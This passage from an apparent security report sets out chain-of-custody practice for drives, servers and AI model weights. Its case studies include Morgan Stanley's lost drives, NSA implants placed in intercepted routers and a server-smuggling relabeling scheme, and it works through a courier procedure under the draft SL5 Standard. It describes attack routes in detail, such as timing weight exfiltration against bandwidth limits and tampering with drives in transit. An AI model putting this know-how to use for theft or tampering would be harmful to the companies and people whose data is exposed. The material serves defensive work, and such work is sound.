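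Even a real certificate of destruction is only a statement by the company paid to destroy the device. A dishonest recycler can sign the certificate and sell the drive. The contract also made missing certificates hard to notice, because the recycler issued them only for devices it destroyed. If a device had no certificate, the recycler might have wiped and resold it as agreed, or it might be in a stranger's office with data still on it. To tell the difference, the bank had to compare the certificates and wiping records with a list of every device that had left.

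Morgan Stanley already had strict rules for backup tapes. A vendor could keep them for at most 24 hours before destroying them, preferably by shredding and then incinerating them. The bank was supposed to check a random sample afterwards and get a certificate that stated the method. The SEC found that these rules weren't followed for any of the roughly 40,000 tapes the moving company handled across two projects. For 32,000 of them, the bank had a certificate that didn't state the method. For the 8,000 from the data center, it had only AnythingIT's email replying to a question the bank sent in January 2018. The lot number in that question didn't match AnythingIT's records.

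### How much came back

Morgan Stanley bought back the consultant's drives. In June 2021 it obtained another 14 from a different buyer, and 13 of those contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Those 14 were about 1.4% of the roughly 1,000 drives in the arrays. In September 2022 the SEC reported that the vast majority of the drives were still missing.

The customers' lawsuit ended in a settlement with a $60 million fund, separate from the OCC's penalty of the same size. The *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2021) also describes a commitment to pay an outside firm to search for missing equipment for 12 months. According to Paben, the customers' lawyers negotiated this search after learning that someone had recently bought another of the bank's old devices online.

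In its order, the SEC says that in July 2020 the bank notified approximately 15 million customers about the data center equipment. The SEC's press release, *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), applies the same figure to five years of failures. Neither document gives the number of people whose data someone read. The bank has repeatedly said it knows of no misuse, but it can't examine the drives it no longer has.

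A storage array splits data across its drives, so a buyer generally needs most of them, in the right order, to read everything. For this reason, Morgan Stanley's policy advised against transporting several drives from one array together, or else called for secure transport. The movers left the drives in their shelves, and AnythingIT sold the shelves with the drives still in place, which made the drives easier to use. An unencrypted array of model weights handled this way would also reach its buyer assembled.

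### Encryption that was available but off

The bank's second loss involved small servers in its branch offices, which kept fragments of recently opened documents so that staff didn't have to wait for a distant data center. Morgan Stanley retired about 500 of these servers in 2019 and found in February 2020 that four were missing. In 2021 it checked its records for all the branch devices it had ever used, including those retired before 2019, and couldn't locate another 38, bringing the total to 42. S&P Global, relaying a Reuters report based on court papers, states that the bank later recovered the missing servers that it had retired in 2019, but the SEC's order doesn't mention a recovery.

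The servers could encrypt their data, but the bank didn't turn encryption on until 2018. Because of a manufacturer's flaw, the software encrypted only data written after that, so older data stayed readable. Deleted files could also remain readable, because deleting a file normally leaves its contents on the disk until new data overwrites them.

Financial Planning's *Morgan Stanley asks court to throw out data security lawsuit* quotes letters to state attorneys general in which the bank blamed the software flaw. The bank's delay in turning on encryption also contributed. The flaw affected data that was already on a server when encryption started, so the software would have had no old data to miss if the bank had turned encryption on before using the servers.

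An administrator who checked one of these servers in 2019 could have seen that encryption was on and wrongly concluded that the disk was safe to lose. A company that stores model weights should turn encryption on while a drive is empty, then read the raw disk to confirm that the encryption works. If it later discovers an unencrypted drive, it should treat everything ever written to that drive as exposed until it has dealt with the old data.

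### Three remedies

If Morgan Stanley had put two escorts on every truck, they could have helped when the truck arrived at AnythingIT's warehouse. Watching the cargo on the road would have achieved little, since there is no evidence that anyone stole equipment there. The escorts would have needed to work for the bank, because the moving company's own employees would have gone wherever it sent them. They would also have needed written instructions naming the only company allowed to receive the drives, as escorts have under the federal rules for classified freight. With both, they could have stopped the diversion to an unapproved buyer. If the truck had gone to the right recycler, they would have left after the handover without learning whether the drives were wiped.

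Checking the serial numbers of departing drives against the destruction company's list would have closed a different gap in custody, between handing over a drive and destroying its data. After the switch to AnythingIT, there would have been no destruction records, so the first batch without them should have alerted the bank. Those drives might already have been on sale, but the bank could have kept the rest.

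The destroyer has to scan the drives at the shredder, preferably with someone from the bank present. AnythingIT could have honestly scanned every drive on its loading dock, and the numbers would have matched because the drives had arrived. If the destroyer's list passes through the moving company, the company can send back a copy of the bank's own list instead.

In another Morgan Stanley project, reconciliation went wrong even though the vendor had done its job. In early 2017 the moving company provided a certificate for 61 servers in Weehawken, New Jersey. The bank's rules required the certificate to identify all 244 drives inside them, so the bank asked for a new one, but the serial numbers on it didn't match the bank's records. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives had already been destroyed, so nobody could check the labels,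 and the bank had to get information from the manufacturers to settle the question. Like the phantom disks at Los Alamos, this was a record-keeping error that looked like a loss. Agreeing on which serial number to record and comparing the lists before destruction would have avoided it.

If Morgan Stanley had destroyed the drives before they left the building, the moving company would have had only scrap to sell. The data would have been safe even if the company had still switched recyclers, invented an auction and mislabeled the certificates. The 2023 settlement requires the bank to "continue" destroying devices on site where possible, so it had apparently started doing this by then.

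On-site destruction still needs a count and a second person. In 2010 a contractor spent five days at Brighton General Hospital in the UK destroying about 1,000 hard drives, which the hospital kept in a room with a keypad lock. According to the UK data protection regulator's statement *NHS Trust fined £325,000 following data breach affecting thousands of patients* (ICO, 2012), staff "usually" supervised him. He still removed at least 252 drives, some of which turned up in online auctions, and the hospital trust couldn't explain how he had got them out. Privacy Laws & Business' *Poor data destruction of sexual health and staff data* reports that the work had passed through two layers of subcontractors, ultimately without a written contract or an audit trail. The contractor should have provided a certificate listing each drive's serial number, but Local Government Lawyer quotes the regulator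 as saying there was only "one generic document" for the whole batch. Counting the drives each evening would probably have revealed the theft on the first day he took any.

Shredding drives means giving up their resale value, but Morgan Stanley never collected its share of the resale proceeds anyway. The two federal penalties, the customers' fund, $8.2 million for notifying customers and running the settlement, and the payment to the states add up to about $170 million, roughly 1,700 times what the bank allegedly saved by hiring a moving company.

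## Servers and network equipment intercepted before delivery

In June 2010 an article in an internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, explained how the agency tampered with network equipment on its way to customers. The article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, became public in May 2014 through Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*.

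The agency and its partners intercepted shipments of servers or routers and redirected them to a secret location. Staff there opened the boxes, installed "beacon implants" that would later contact the agency's computers, repackaged the devices and sent them on to the customer. One photograph shows people carefully opening a package, and another shows a "load station" where staff installed a beacon.

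One set of devices was going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, for its part of the internet backbone. A beacon called back several months later. The agency then discovered that a mobile phone network used the same backbone, and it began collecting records of who called whom and from where. That led to records from other networks in the region and to the content of some calls.

The article's text doesn't name a manufacturer, but TechRadar's *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export* identifies the carton in the photograph as Cisco's. According to eWeek, Cisco's general counsel replied on 13 May that the company doesn't work with any government to alter its products. His statement is compatible with the article, since the agency wouldn't need Cisco's help to open a box that had already left the factory. Two days later, Cisco's chief executive complained in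 a letter to President Obama that such allegations would hurt sales of all American network equipment (Scuiletti, 2014).

Cisco also tried a practical defense, shipping equipment to fake addresses, as Schneier (2015) reported in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. This helps if the interceptors choose boxes by the customer's name. But somebody at the fake address has to receive the box and forward it, which adds another holder to the chain, and the staff who process the order may still know the real customer.

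Maass notes in *Core Secrets* that the article doesn't explain how the agency got the packages, and that later documents suggest clandestine agents may have intercepted and altered equipment in the field. The article also doesn't say how many shipments the agency altered or whether any customer found an implant.

### Why an empty server needs custody

Someone who intercepts a new server before delivery could alter it so that it later leaks whatever the owner puts on it, even if it is by then in a locked room with two people watching it. Encrypting the server's contents in transit would not prevent this, because a new server, unlike a drive carrying model weights, has nothing on it to read.

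The people who handle a new server have little reason to think of it as sensitive, which makes custody harder. Custody is also easier in one way, because a buyer who finds a broken seal can refuse the server and lose only money and time, much as IANA can discard a new key before using it.

The Syrian beacon needed a network connection to contact its operators. Under the draft SL5 Standard, the systems that hold weights have no connection to outside networks and sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A similar beacon probably couldn't contact its operators from there. An implant could still sabotage training, weaken encryption keys, or hide weights on a drive that someone later carries out.

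### From factory to rack

Integrators such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte assemble chips, boards and drives into finished servers. Once packed, a server may pass through half a dozen organizations before anyone switches it on in the buyer's data center.

Two escorts are practical for some of the trip. This is a rough guide for a buyer whose servers come from abroad:

| Stage | Who has the server | Can two escorts watch it? |
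|---|---|---|
| Final assembly and packing | Integrator | Yes for packing and sealing, if the contract allows it |
| Truck to the airport or port | Trucking company | Yes, in the truck or a following car |
| Flight or sea voyage | Freight carrier | Only loading and unloading, and only if the operator lets them in |
| Customs | Government | Usually not, and officers may open the crate |
| Warehouse | Logistics company | For a night or two, but hardly for two months |
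| Loading dock and acceptance room | Buyer | Yes |

The buyer has to accept the carrier's custody for the flight, customs and most of the time in storage, and check the server afterwards. Overhaul's *Building the future of AI with AI hardware security* claims that AI servers are often most vulnerable while waiting, changing hands or close to their destination. Overhaul sells cargo security, so it has an interest in the claim, but a stationary crate is easier to open than a moving one.

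Escorts at packing should photograph the seals and bring back their own copy of the seal numbers. Like any escorts, they need to understand the work they are watching. A tracker in the crate can help cover the stages without escorts, since it could reveal a detour to an unexpected building, but it won't detect someone opening the crate in the expected warehouse.

US authorities hid trackers in shipments they suspected of heading illegally to China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report based on anonymous sources and relayed by *Tom's Hardware* in *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers in the boxes and smaller ones inside the servers, according to *U.S. Authorities Secretly Embed Trackers in Chip Shipments to Curb Smuggling* (Harikrishnan, 2025). Dell said it wasn't aware of this, and it isn't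 clear who installs the trackers or where.

If the report is right, somebody hid trackers in AI servers before they reached the customer, which is physically much like what the NSA did in 2010. Resellers found some of the trackers by looking, but some were as large as a smartphone, which probably made them easier to spot. A buyer who finds an unexplained device in a server can't know whether the police or a spy put it there, and should isolate the server either way.

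A manufacturer's records may stop at the first delivery. In November 2026, Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace servers reportedly in Shanghai to a shipment it had made to Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company didn't know how the servers had got to China. It relied on customers' written promises not to divert the equipment.

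Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can help locate chips that are running, but not those in a server still in its crate. It also wouldn't report to Nvidia from a network with no outside connection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in the region must now join the Fleet Intelligence program to become official partners.

### Checking a server on arrival

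NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public guide to electronic checks. It describes a working prototype built with equipment from Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Seagate, and recommends testing new machines on a quarantine network or otherwise isolating them until they pass. The guide deliberately leaves out anything the buyer can't verify electronically, so it doesn't cover seals or X-rays. It covers laptops and ordinary servers, but not AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models.

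Two people compare the seals with the photographs and numbers that the escorts brought back, then compare the serial numbers on the server and its parts with the integrator's list. These checks can catch a wrong delivery or a crate that was clumsily opened, but they miss tampering by an attacker who can reseal the crate and fakes with the right label.

A US criminal case shows that a label proves little. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a sales manager and a contractor with diverting servers to China. According to CFO Dive, the servers allegedly went through Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm moved them into unmarked boxes. Thousands of non-working replicas allegedly stayed behind for inspectors to count.

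Before a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, the contractor and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and move them onto replicas, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that surveillance cameras allegedly filmed a relabeling session and that the fakes fooled the department. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the co-founder had pleaded not guilty. A broker in the case has since pleaded guilty, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

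The alleged scheme used replicas to mislead inspectors about where the servers were. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas. A buyer checking whether a delivered server is the right one can be misled in the same way if they only look at it.

At the factory, the manufacturer creates a signed component manifest, which lists the server's parts, their serial numbers, and the identity of a security chip inside the server. The chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds secret keys. If a thief edits the list, the cryptographic signature becomes invalid, and the list can't be used with another server unless the matching chip is moved too.

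Dell's version works in this order:

1. The tool reads the manifest from the server and checks that the signature leads back to Dell's own root certificate.
2. It challenges the server's management controller to prove that it holds the secret key that matches the manifest.
3. If either check fails, it stops before trusting any of the listed parts.
4. It takes an inventory of the server and reports any part that someone has swapped or removed.

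None of this needs a network connection, so it can be done in an isolated acceptance room. The buyer should get the root certificate directly from the manufacturer, for the same reason that seal numbers shouldn't travel in the crate.

Diamond and colleagues gave Intel's tool a manifest for a different machine, and the check correctly failed. They also swapped a component in a simulated laptop, and their monitoring system detected the change. These are useful tests of mistakes and crude substitutions, but nobody was trying to avoid detection. The researchers state that their analysis wasn't a red-team exercise, in which specialists play the attacker.

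A manifest check can only compare parts that report identifying information. A tiny circuit on a cable may not appear in the inventory, and a replacement part could report the serial number of the original. If someone tampered with the server before the factory signed the manifest, the check would accept the altered parts.

After a legitimate repair, such as replacing a memory module, the device no longer matches its original component list. The owner can record the change by signing a supplement called a delta certificate. Anyone who can sign one alone can also approve an implant, so signing is a good step at which to require two people.

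In **firmware measurement**, the buyer computes a hash of the firmware and compares it with the manufacturer's value. The check requires the right value, which isn't always easy to get. For the Seagate drives in NIST's prototype, the project team received the values privately and built them into the tool.

This step misses any firmware that the tool doesn't measure, and a server has a lot of it, in network cards, power supplies and drives as well as on the main board. It also misses malicious code that the manufacturer shipped. Altered firmware can also fake its own hash, just as it can fake a drive's contents.

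Attestation makes it harder for a tampered device to report false measurements, because the device signs them with a key that its ordinary firmware can't read. With the Seagate drives, the server sends 16 random bytes and the drive returns a signed message about its firmware. The server checks the signature against Seagate's certificates. The random bytes are new each time, so an attacker can't replay an answer recorded from an untampered drive.

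Attestation is the strongest replacement for the missing part of the custody record. If the key is secure, the buyer can confirm that this is the drive Seagate made and that it is running approved firmware, without trusting the airline or the warehouse. The check is also easy to repeat. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to support attestation so that whoever supplies sensitive data can check them before sending it. A company could then refuse to load weights onto any accelerator that failed, including one that passed on delivery six months earlier.

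But the proof covers only the device's identity and the firmware it measures. A component that reads the signals between two chips can leave both unchanged. A server held for a week while someone installed such a component would still pass, as would a genuine server in the wrong country. Thiergart and colleagues also note that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, which an interceptor would use.

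**X-rays and teardown.** The buyer can X-ray a server or take it apart, then compare it with one known to be good. This gives the best chance of finding an added component that has no noticeable effect while the server runs. The reference server should preferably be bought through another route, because two servers from the same intercepted shipment might have the same implant. The comparison can miss a change inside a chip. Taking a server apart also gives the inspectors a chance to damage it or tamper with it, so this work needs two people too.

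Few buyers would dismantle every server. Inspecting a sample is a reasonable way to look for a bad batch of counterfeit parts, but it works badly against a targeted attack, which may alter only one server. Suppose a company receives 1,000 servers and takes apart 20 chosen at random, and its inspectors always recognize an implant. If 50 of the 1,000 servers contain implants, the inspectors have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one server does, the chance is 2%.

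### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The draft SL5 Standard covers these checks mainly through three numbered controls from NIST's catalogue.

SR-9, on tamper resistance and detection, requires "comprehensive" protection for accelerators that handle weights. This protection must cover every place where confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores, not just the chip that stores the keys. The response to an attack may include erasing sensitive data. Under a related control, SR-9(1), chip makers should use anti-tamper techniques during design, manufacturing and integration, because a backdoor added in the factory could bypass all other protections. NIST's own explanation of that control also lists delivery, which the draft's added guidance doesn't mention.

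SR-10 requires physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Repeat inspections are useful because someone could alter a server during a repair, and inspectors may later learn what to look for.

SR-5(2) requires the company to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the server can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. Because these are mainly tests of the design, they can show that a model of accelerator has working defenses, but they can't rule out that someone tampered with the 980 untested accelerators in transit.

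The draft leaves many practical decisions to the company. It doesn't set a sample size or an inspection interval, and it leaves the choice of anti-tamper mechanisms to a risk assessment. For inspection and most other supply chain controls, it refers to NIST SP 800-161, a general guide to supply chain risk. Diamond and colleagues reproduce that guide's entry for an adversary who intercepts hardware from a legitimate supplier and modifies or replaces it. A company still has to turn this guidance into instructions for its loading dock staff.

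The chain of custody also has to start early. Thiergart and colleagues want contracts to specify attestation and tamper protection while chips are still being designed, since a buyer can't add them at delivery. The same contracts could require signed manifests and allow escorts at the factory.

The draft includes a defense for network equipment that doesn't depend on finding the implant. Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. The stated reason is to guard against a flaw in one supplier's product, but the requirement should also help against interception. Someone who alters one device would still have to get past the other supplier's encryption, provided that the two devices are delivered separately.

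## Carrying model weights between sites on encrypted drives

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The weights were for the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which was running o3 on a classified network by the end of August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data.

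Armed guards help against robbery, but like any escorts who don't understand the work, they don't provide two-person integrity.

### Why the draft SL5 Standard puts weights on drives

Under the draft SL5 Standard, carrying weights between sites on drives could become routine. A company trains and runs its protected models inside weight enclaves, each in a single building. It can have enclaves in several buildings but can't connect them directly by network. Researchers outside an enclave send in code and get results back, and hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave.

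Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to be so low that stealing the weights over the network would take too long to be worthwhile, even if nobody noticed. This works only if a model is much larger than everything the company needs to send out. A limit of 1 megabit per second allows about 31,000 tokens of text to leave each second, at four bytes per token. That is plenty for a research team but probably not enough for a company with millions of customers. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for example by combining them or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

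Under the draft, each company sets its own numerical limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The appendix lists the right limit as an open question.

Anything larger than the limit, such as a full copy of the weights for another enclave, has to travel on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards". The draft doesn't specify the safeguards, so the company has to decide how to seal the drive, how many couriers to send and when to send the key.

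### Model sizes and transfer times

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Anyone can download this model, so nobody needs to steal it, but it is a useful example because many companies don't publish the sizes of their best models. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up 2.1 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. The time to send them at 1 megabit per second is

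2.1 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.68 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 194 days.

A thief may be able to manage with less. Companies often round parameters to fewer bits to save memory, usually at some cost in quality. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, for example, describes an 8-bit version of the previous model. Rounding the weights before sending them shortens the theft in proportion:

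| Outbound limit | 16 bits per parameter | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 194 days | 97 days | 49 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours |

A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful copy of its model. These times assume that the thief can use the entire limit, but legitimate traffic would take up some of it, and staff would probably notice if their own results stopped arriving.

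Couriers are much faster. A courier who delivers 100 terabytes in six hours moves an average of

100 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 21,600 seconds ≈ 37 gigabits per second

which is 37,000 times the 1-megabit limit.

This leaves out the time it takes to copy the data. A hard drive that reads and writes 250 megabytes a second would take 2 hours and 20 minutes to write 2.1 terabytes, and staff also need to read the drive once before it leaves and once after it arrives. The three passes add seven hours to a six-hour trip, which brings the average to about 360 megabits per second. For 100 terabytes on five drives working in parallel, each pass takes 22 hours, and the average drops from 37 gigabits per second to about 3. Solid-state drives can be much faster.

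Even at these lower speeds, the exception for physical media lets data leave in a day that the limit should hold back for half a year. An insider who can add a second drive to an approved export, or change its destination, avoids the limit entirely. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the weaknesses attackers can use, and a transfer drive holds such a copy.

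The exception also makes the limit less useful once the drive has left. While the weights are only inside the enclave, a thief has to get 2.1 terabytes across the boundary. A thief who has already copied the encrypted drive needs only the 32-byte key, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 megabit per second.

### A worked transfer

The procedure below is for a company sending 2.1 terabytes of model weights to an enclave a few hours away by road. Most of its steps come from rules for classified drives, the root zone key and AI data centers. Those rules were not written to work together, and no existing rule prescribes the full procedure.

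1. Two people approve the export. The draft SL5 Standard wants dual authorization particularly for operations on protected weights and their keys, and at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of its five clearance levels. The system has to enforce this, for example by splitting a secret between them so that neither can start the export alone. The approval should name the model, the destination and the drive's serial number, because otherwise one of them could redirect the export after the other has agreed to it.
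2. A program inside the enclave encrypts the weights with a new key and writes them to the drive. The draft requires encrypted media but doesn't say where to encrypt them. It allows only tested and signed software in the enclave and bans interactive coding there, so the company can install one export program that never writes unencrypted weights.
3. Staff record the drive's serial number and two hashes, one of the encrypted data and one of the original weights. IANA logs the serial numbers of its modules and publishes a hash of its signing computer's software.
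4. Two people seal the drive in a numbered bag, sign the bag and lock it in a case. This combines IANA's practice with the draft's rule that two people must always be present in rooms with protected systems. The draft bans cameras from those rooms, so they have to photograph the seal just outside.
5. The sender gives the receiving site the serial number, the bag number, the photographs and the hash of the encrypted data, all separately from the drive. The maker of IANA's modules sends its numbers separately for the same reason.
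6. Two couriers take the case directly to the destination, with written instructions that name the people who may receive it. Federal rules allow a lone courier for a Top Secret drive, and the Department of Defense only recommends a second for longer trips with SCI. In this procedure the second courier is there to watch the first. The draft doesn't give couriers a clearance level, but the highest would make sense. The company would then have to rescreen them every 13 months.
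7. Two people at the destination check the numbers and inspect the seal while the couriers wait, then sign for the case. If anything looks wrong, the drive stays disconnected until somebody else decides what to do, as in the seal protocol described earlier.
8. The same two people open the bag, connect the drive to an isolated computer and compare the hash of the encrypted data with the sender's. NIST's guide recommends isolating new machines in the same way. If the drive supports attestation, they also check its firmware.
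9. Two people at the sending site release the key. It goes only to hardware that has proved its identity and firmware, which the draft wants accelerators to be able to do. Waiting until the drive has arrived is an addition, since none of the rules above requires it.
10. The receiving enclave decrypts the weights and compares them with the second hash, which arrived with the key. Staff then sanitize the drive or return it, and it stays in the custody log until they have finished.

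The procedure needs at least six people if the same two approve the export, seal the drive and release the key. Neither of those two should be a courier, because a courier who can also release the key would need only one colleague's help to open the drive on the way.

The receiving site can use the hash of the encrypted data to reject a bad drive before anyone sends the key. The site can also detect whether a thief has substituted a genuine drive from an earlier transfer, which would have valid encryption and perhaps a plausible label but a different hash.

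### Sending the key last

If the drive disappears or arrives in a torn bag, the sender destroys the key, encrypts the weights with a new one and sends another drive. Destroying the key cryptographically erases the first drive, even though somebody else may be holding it. This works only if no other copy of the key exists, so the company has to keep the key out of its ordinary backups. The key doesn't need a backup because the original weights are still in the first enclave.

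This order also helps the couriers, because they can't give up a key they don't have, however much a robber threatens them. A border officer could seize the drive but couldn't make the couriers unlock it.

A company can combine this with IANA's practice of delivering a key before using it. Weeks before the transfer, the company delivers a long-term key to a hardware security module at the destination, and replaces that key if it has any doubts about the trip. On the day of the transfer, it encrypts the drive's key with the long-term key and sends the encrypted key after the drive has arrived. Anyone who intercepts the encrypted key also needs the module to decrypt it.

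The company could send the message over the network between its sites, which two encryption devices already protect under the draft. If it doesn't trust the network with the message, it can send a second pair of couriers once the drive has arrived, though this could add a day to the transfer. COMSEC rules require two people for Top Secret keys, so there is better precedent for the second pair than for the first.

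Holding back the key protects the weights only if somebody notices a problem. If inspectors miss 60% of tampering, as in the earlier example, they will usually accept a drive that a thief has copied, and the sender will release the key. The thief then needs an accomplice at the destination who can get the key. The accomplice can take it at any time while it exists, so the receiving site should destroy it once the weights have passed the second check.

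### If the encryption is strong, why send couriers?

A company could mail the encrypted drive, since nobody can read it without the key. Cloud providers have moved customers' data in roughly this way for years. Amazon's Snowball, for example, is a rugged storage device that a customer fills with data and hands to an ordinary parcel carrier. Amazon ships the device without the file and code that unlock it, which the customer gets online. The device encrypts the data, and Amazon wipes the device after copying the data into its own storage. Microsoft and Google have offered similar appliances.

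These appliances show that separate keys can replace couriers for a lot of ordinary business data. A thief who steals one from a delivery van can't read the data, because nobody can try every possible 256-bit key. Couriers therefore don't make the data any safer from a thief who has only the drive and no prospect of getting the key. It's less clear that separate keys are enough for weights, because the adversary in the draft SL5 Standard has four ways around the encryption.

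Somebody could mishandle a key by emailing it to a colleague, leaving it in a log file or using it for every drive. A thief who had kept a copy of the encrypted drive could then read it. He might also have recorded the network traffic that carried the key, and a sufficiently large quantum computer would break much of the public-key cryptography that protects such traffic. Couriers help because a leaked key is useless to someone who never had access to the drive.

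**Flaws in self-encrypting drives.** Some drives encrypt their own contents and unlock them with a password. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University in the Netherlands announced that they had bypassed this protection on several popular solid-state drives. In some models, the firmware checked the password but didn't use it to protect the encryption key, so someone who altered the firmware could skip the check and read everything. In the worked transfer, the weights are already encrypted when they reach the drive, so the drive's own encryption is a second layer that the company doesn't have to rely on.

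Attackers who can't read the weights could still alter the drive and use it to get into the receiving enclave. A transfer drive is one of the few outside objects that staff regularly connect to an enclave's computers. The NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce lists portable storage devices as one way of inserting malicious code, and Nevo includes the malicious placement of portable devices and access to isolated networks among possible attacks.

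Encryption with a built-in integrity check detects changes to the weights, but not to the drive's firmware or circuit board. A USB drive, for instance, could return the correct data and later act as a keyboard and type commands. This is why step 8 uses an isolated computer. Copying the encrypted data from there to a drive that has never left the building would be even safer, because then the drive that travelled never connects to the enclave.

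An implant in the receiving enclave could also hide data on a returning drive, and the couriers would unknowingly carry it out, bypassing the bandwidth limit. Destroying the drive at the destination avoids this.

The draft aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a company's models. Encryption doesn't protect availability, because an encrypted drive can still be lost or delayed. Losing one usually delays the transfer by only a day or two, since the sender can make another. But Thiergart (2025) argues in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers, that rivals will have much stronger incentives to sabotage each other once AI systems do much of the research on new AI. She thinks a company sabotaged at that point might never catch up, although nobody knows how long the delay would have to be.

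The company could send two drives by different routes, so that losing one wouldn't delay the transfer. However, this puts a second encrypted copy outside the enclave and gives a thief two chances to copy the encrypted weights.

If the hardware generated the keys properly and never exposed them, and staff destroyed them on time, then mishandled keys are no longer a reason to use couriers, and flaws in the drive's own encryption don't matter. The remaining concerns are availability, which a spare drive mostly addresses, and tampering. Someone who intercepts the drive could alter it, as the NSA did with network equipment, so the company still has a good reason to keep it out of warehouses and sorting centers. In this case, watching the drive mostly protects the site that receives it from a drive that has been altered.

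It's hard for a company to know that its keys are secure, especially if an adversary may have recruited someone who handles them. Sending two couriers for a day costs very little compared with training a model, so it's a reasonable precaution. But a lone courier can only copy or tamper with an encrypted drive, while a lone key custodian can make every copy readable, so if a company has enough trusted people for only one pair, that pair should handle the key.

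### Four suitcases to Malaysia

The best-documented recent case of AI data travelling by hand had a different purpose, which was to use advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls made hard to get in China. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases of Hard* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with these chips at a Malaysian data center. Malaysia's government was still checking the account a week later, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025).

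The 60 drives held 80 terabytes in total, or about 1.3 terabytes each, of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives to evade U.S* instead takes 80 terabytes as the amount on each drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes. The engineers flew because an internet transfer could take months, which fits the smaller total better. At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days to transfer, while 4.8 petabytes would take about 12 years.

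In 2025, the engineers divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicions at Malaysian customs. On the same trip the year before, they had carried all the drives in one piece of luggage. Dividing the drives also meant that losing one bag would lose only a quarter of the data, but it didn't provide two-person integrity, because each engineer could be alone with his own suitcase. Huang and Lin don't mention encryption, seals or a log.

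The company spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting its training program before the flight, since major changes would be difficult afterwards. A company that sends weights has a smaller version of the same problem, because replacing a damaged file takes another courier trip rather than a few minutes over a network. Reading the whole drive before it leaves takes a couple of hours and avoids most of these failures.

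The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters. The outbound luggage held well over a hundred times as much data, but the finished model traveled only on the return flight, where it fit on a single drive. Size is an equally poor guide to how closely a company should guard shipments between its own sites. A rule that assigns two couriers only to large shipments would send the most valuable drive with a single courier.

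### Training one model at several sites

Delivering a finished model takes one trip. Training a model at several sites is much harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates, called gradients. These include a value for adjusting each parameter, so a full set at 16 bits is as large as the model. In ordinary training, chips exchange gradients many times an hour. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange for the example model would take 194 days.

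Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule on physical media may make this kind of training infeasible, or require methods very different from current ones. They give one example, which they call speculative, using reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. Each site could run its own attempts all day, and couriers would bring the gradients together once a day.

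With the hard drives described above, a delivery takes about 13 hours, so two sites that swap drives could barely keep to a daily schedule. If one site combines the updates and sends back the result, the round trip takes 26 hours, which is too long for a daily schedule. Drives ten times as fast would cut the round trip to a little over 13 hours, most of it spent on the road.

Two sites that swap drives every day send 730 drives a year. If each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unnoticed compromise, the chance of at least one in a year is about 7%. The risk per trip would probably rise over time, since people who have found 400 seals intact won't look at the next one very closely. An attacker would also have a year to study the route, and daily trips make it difficult to vary the timing.

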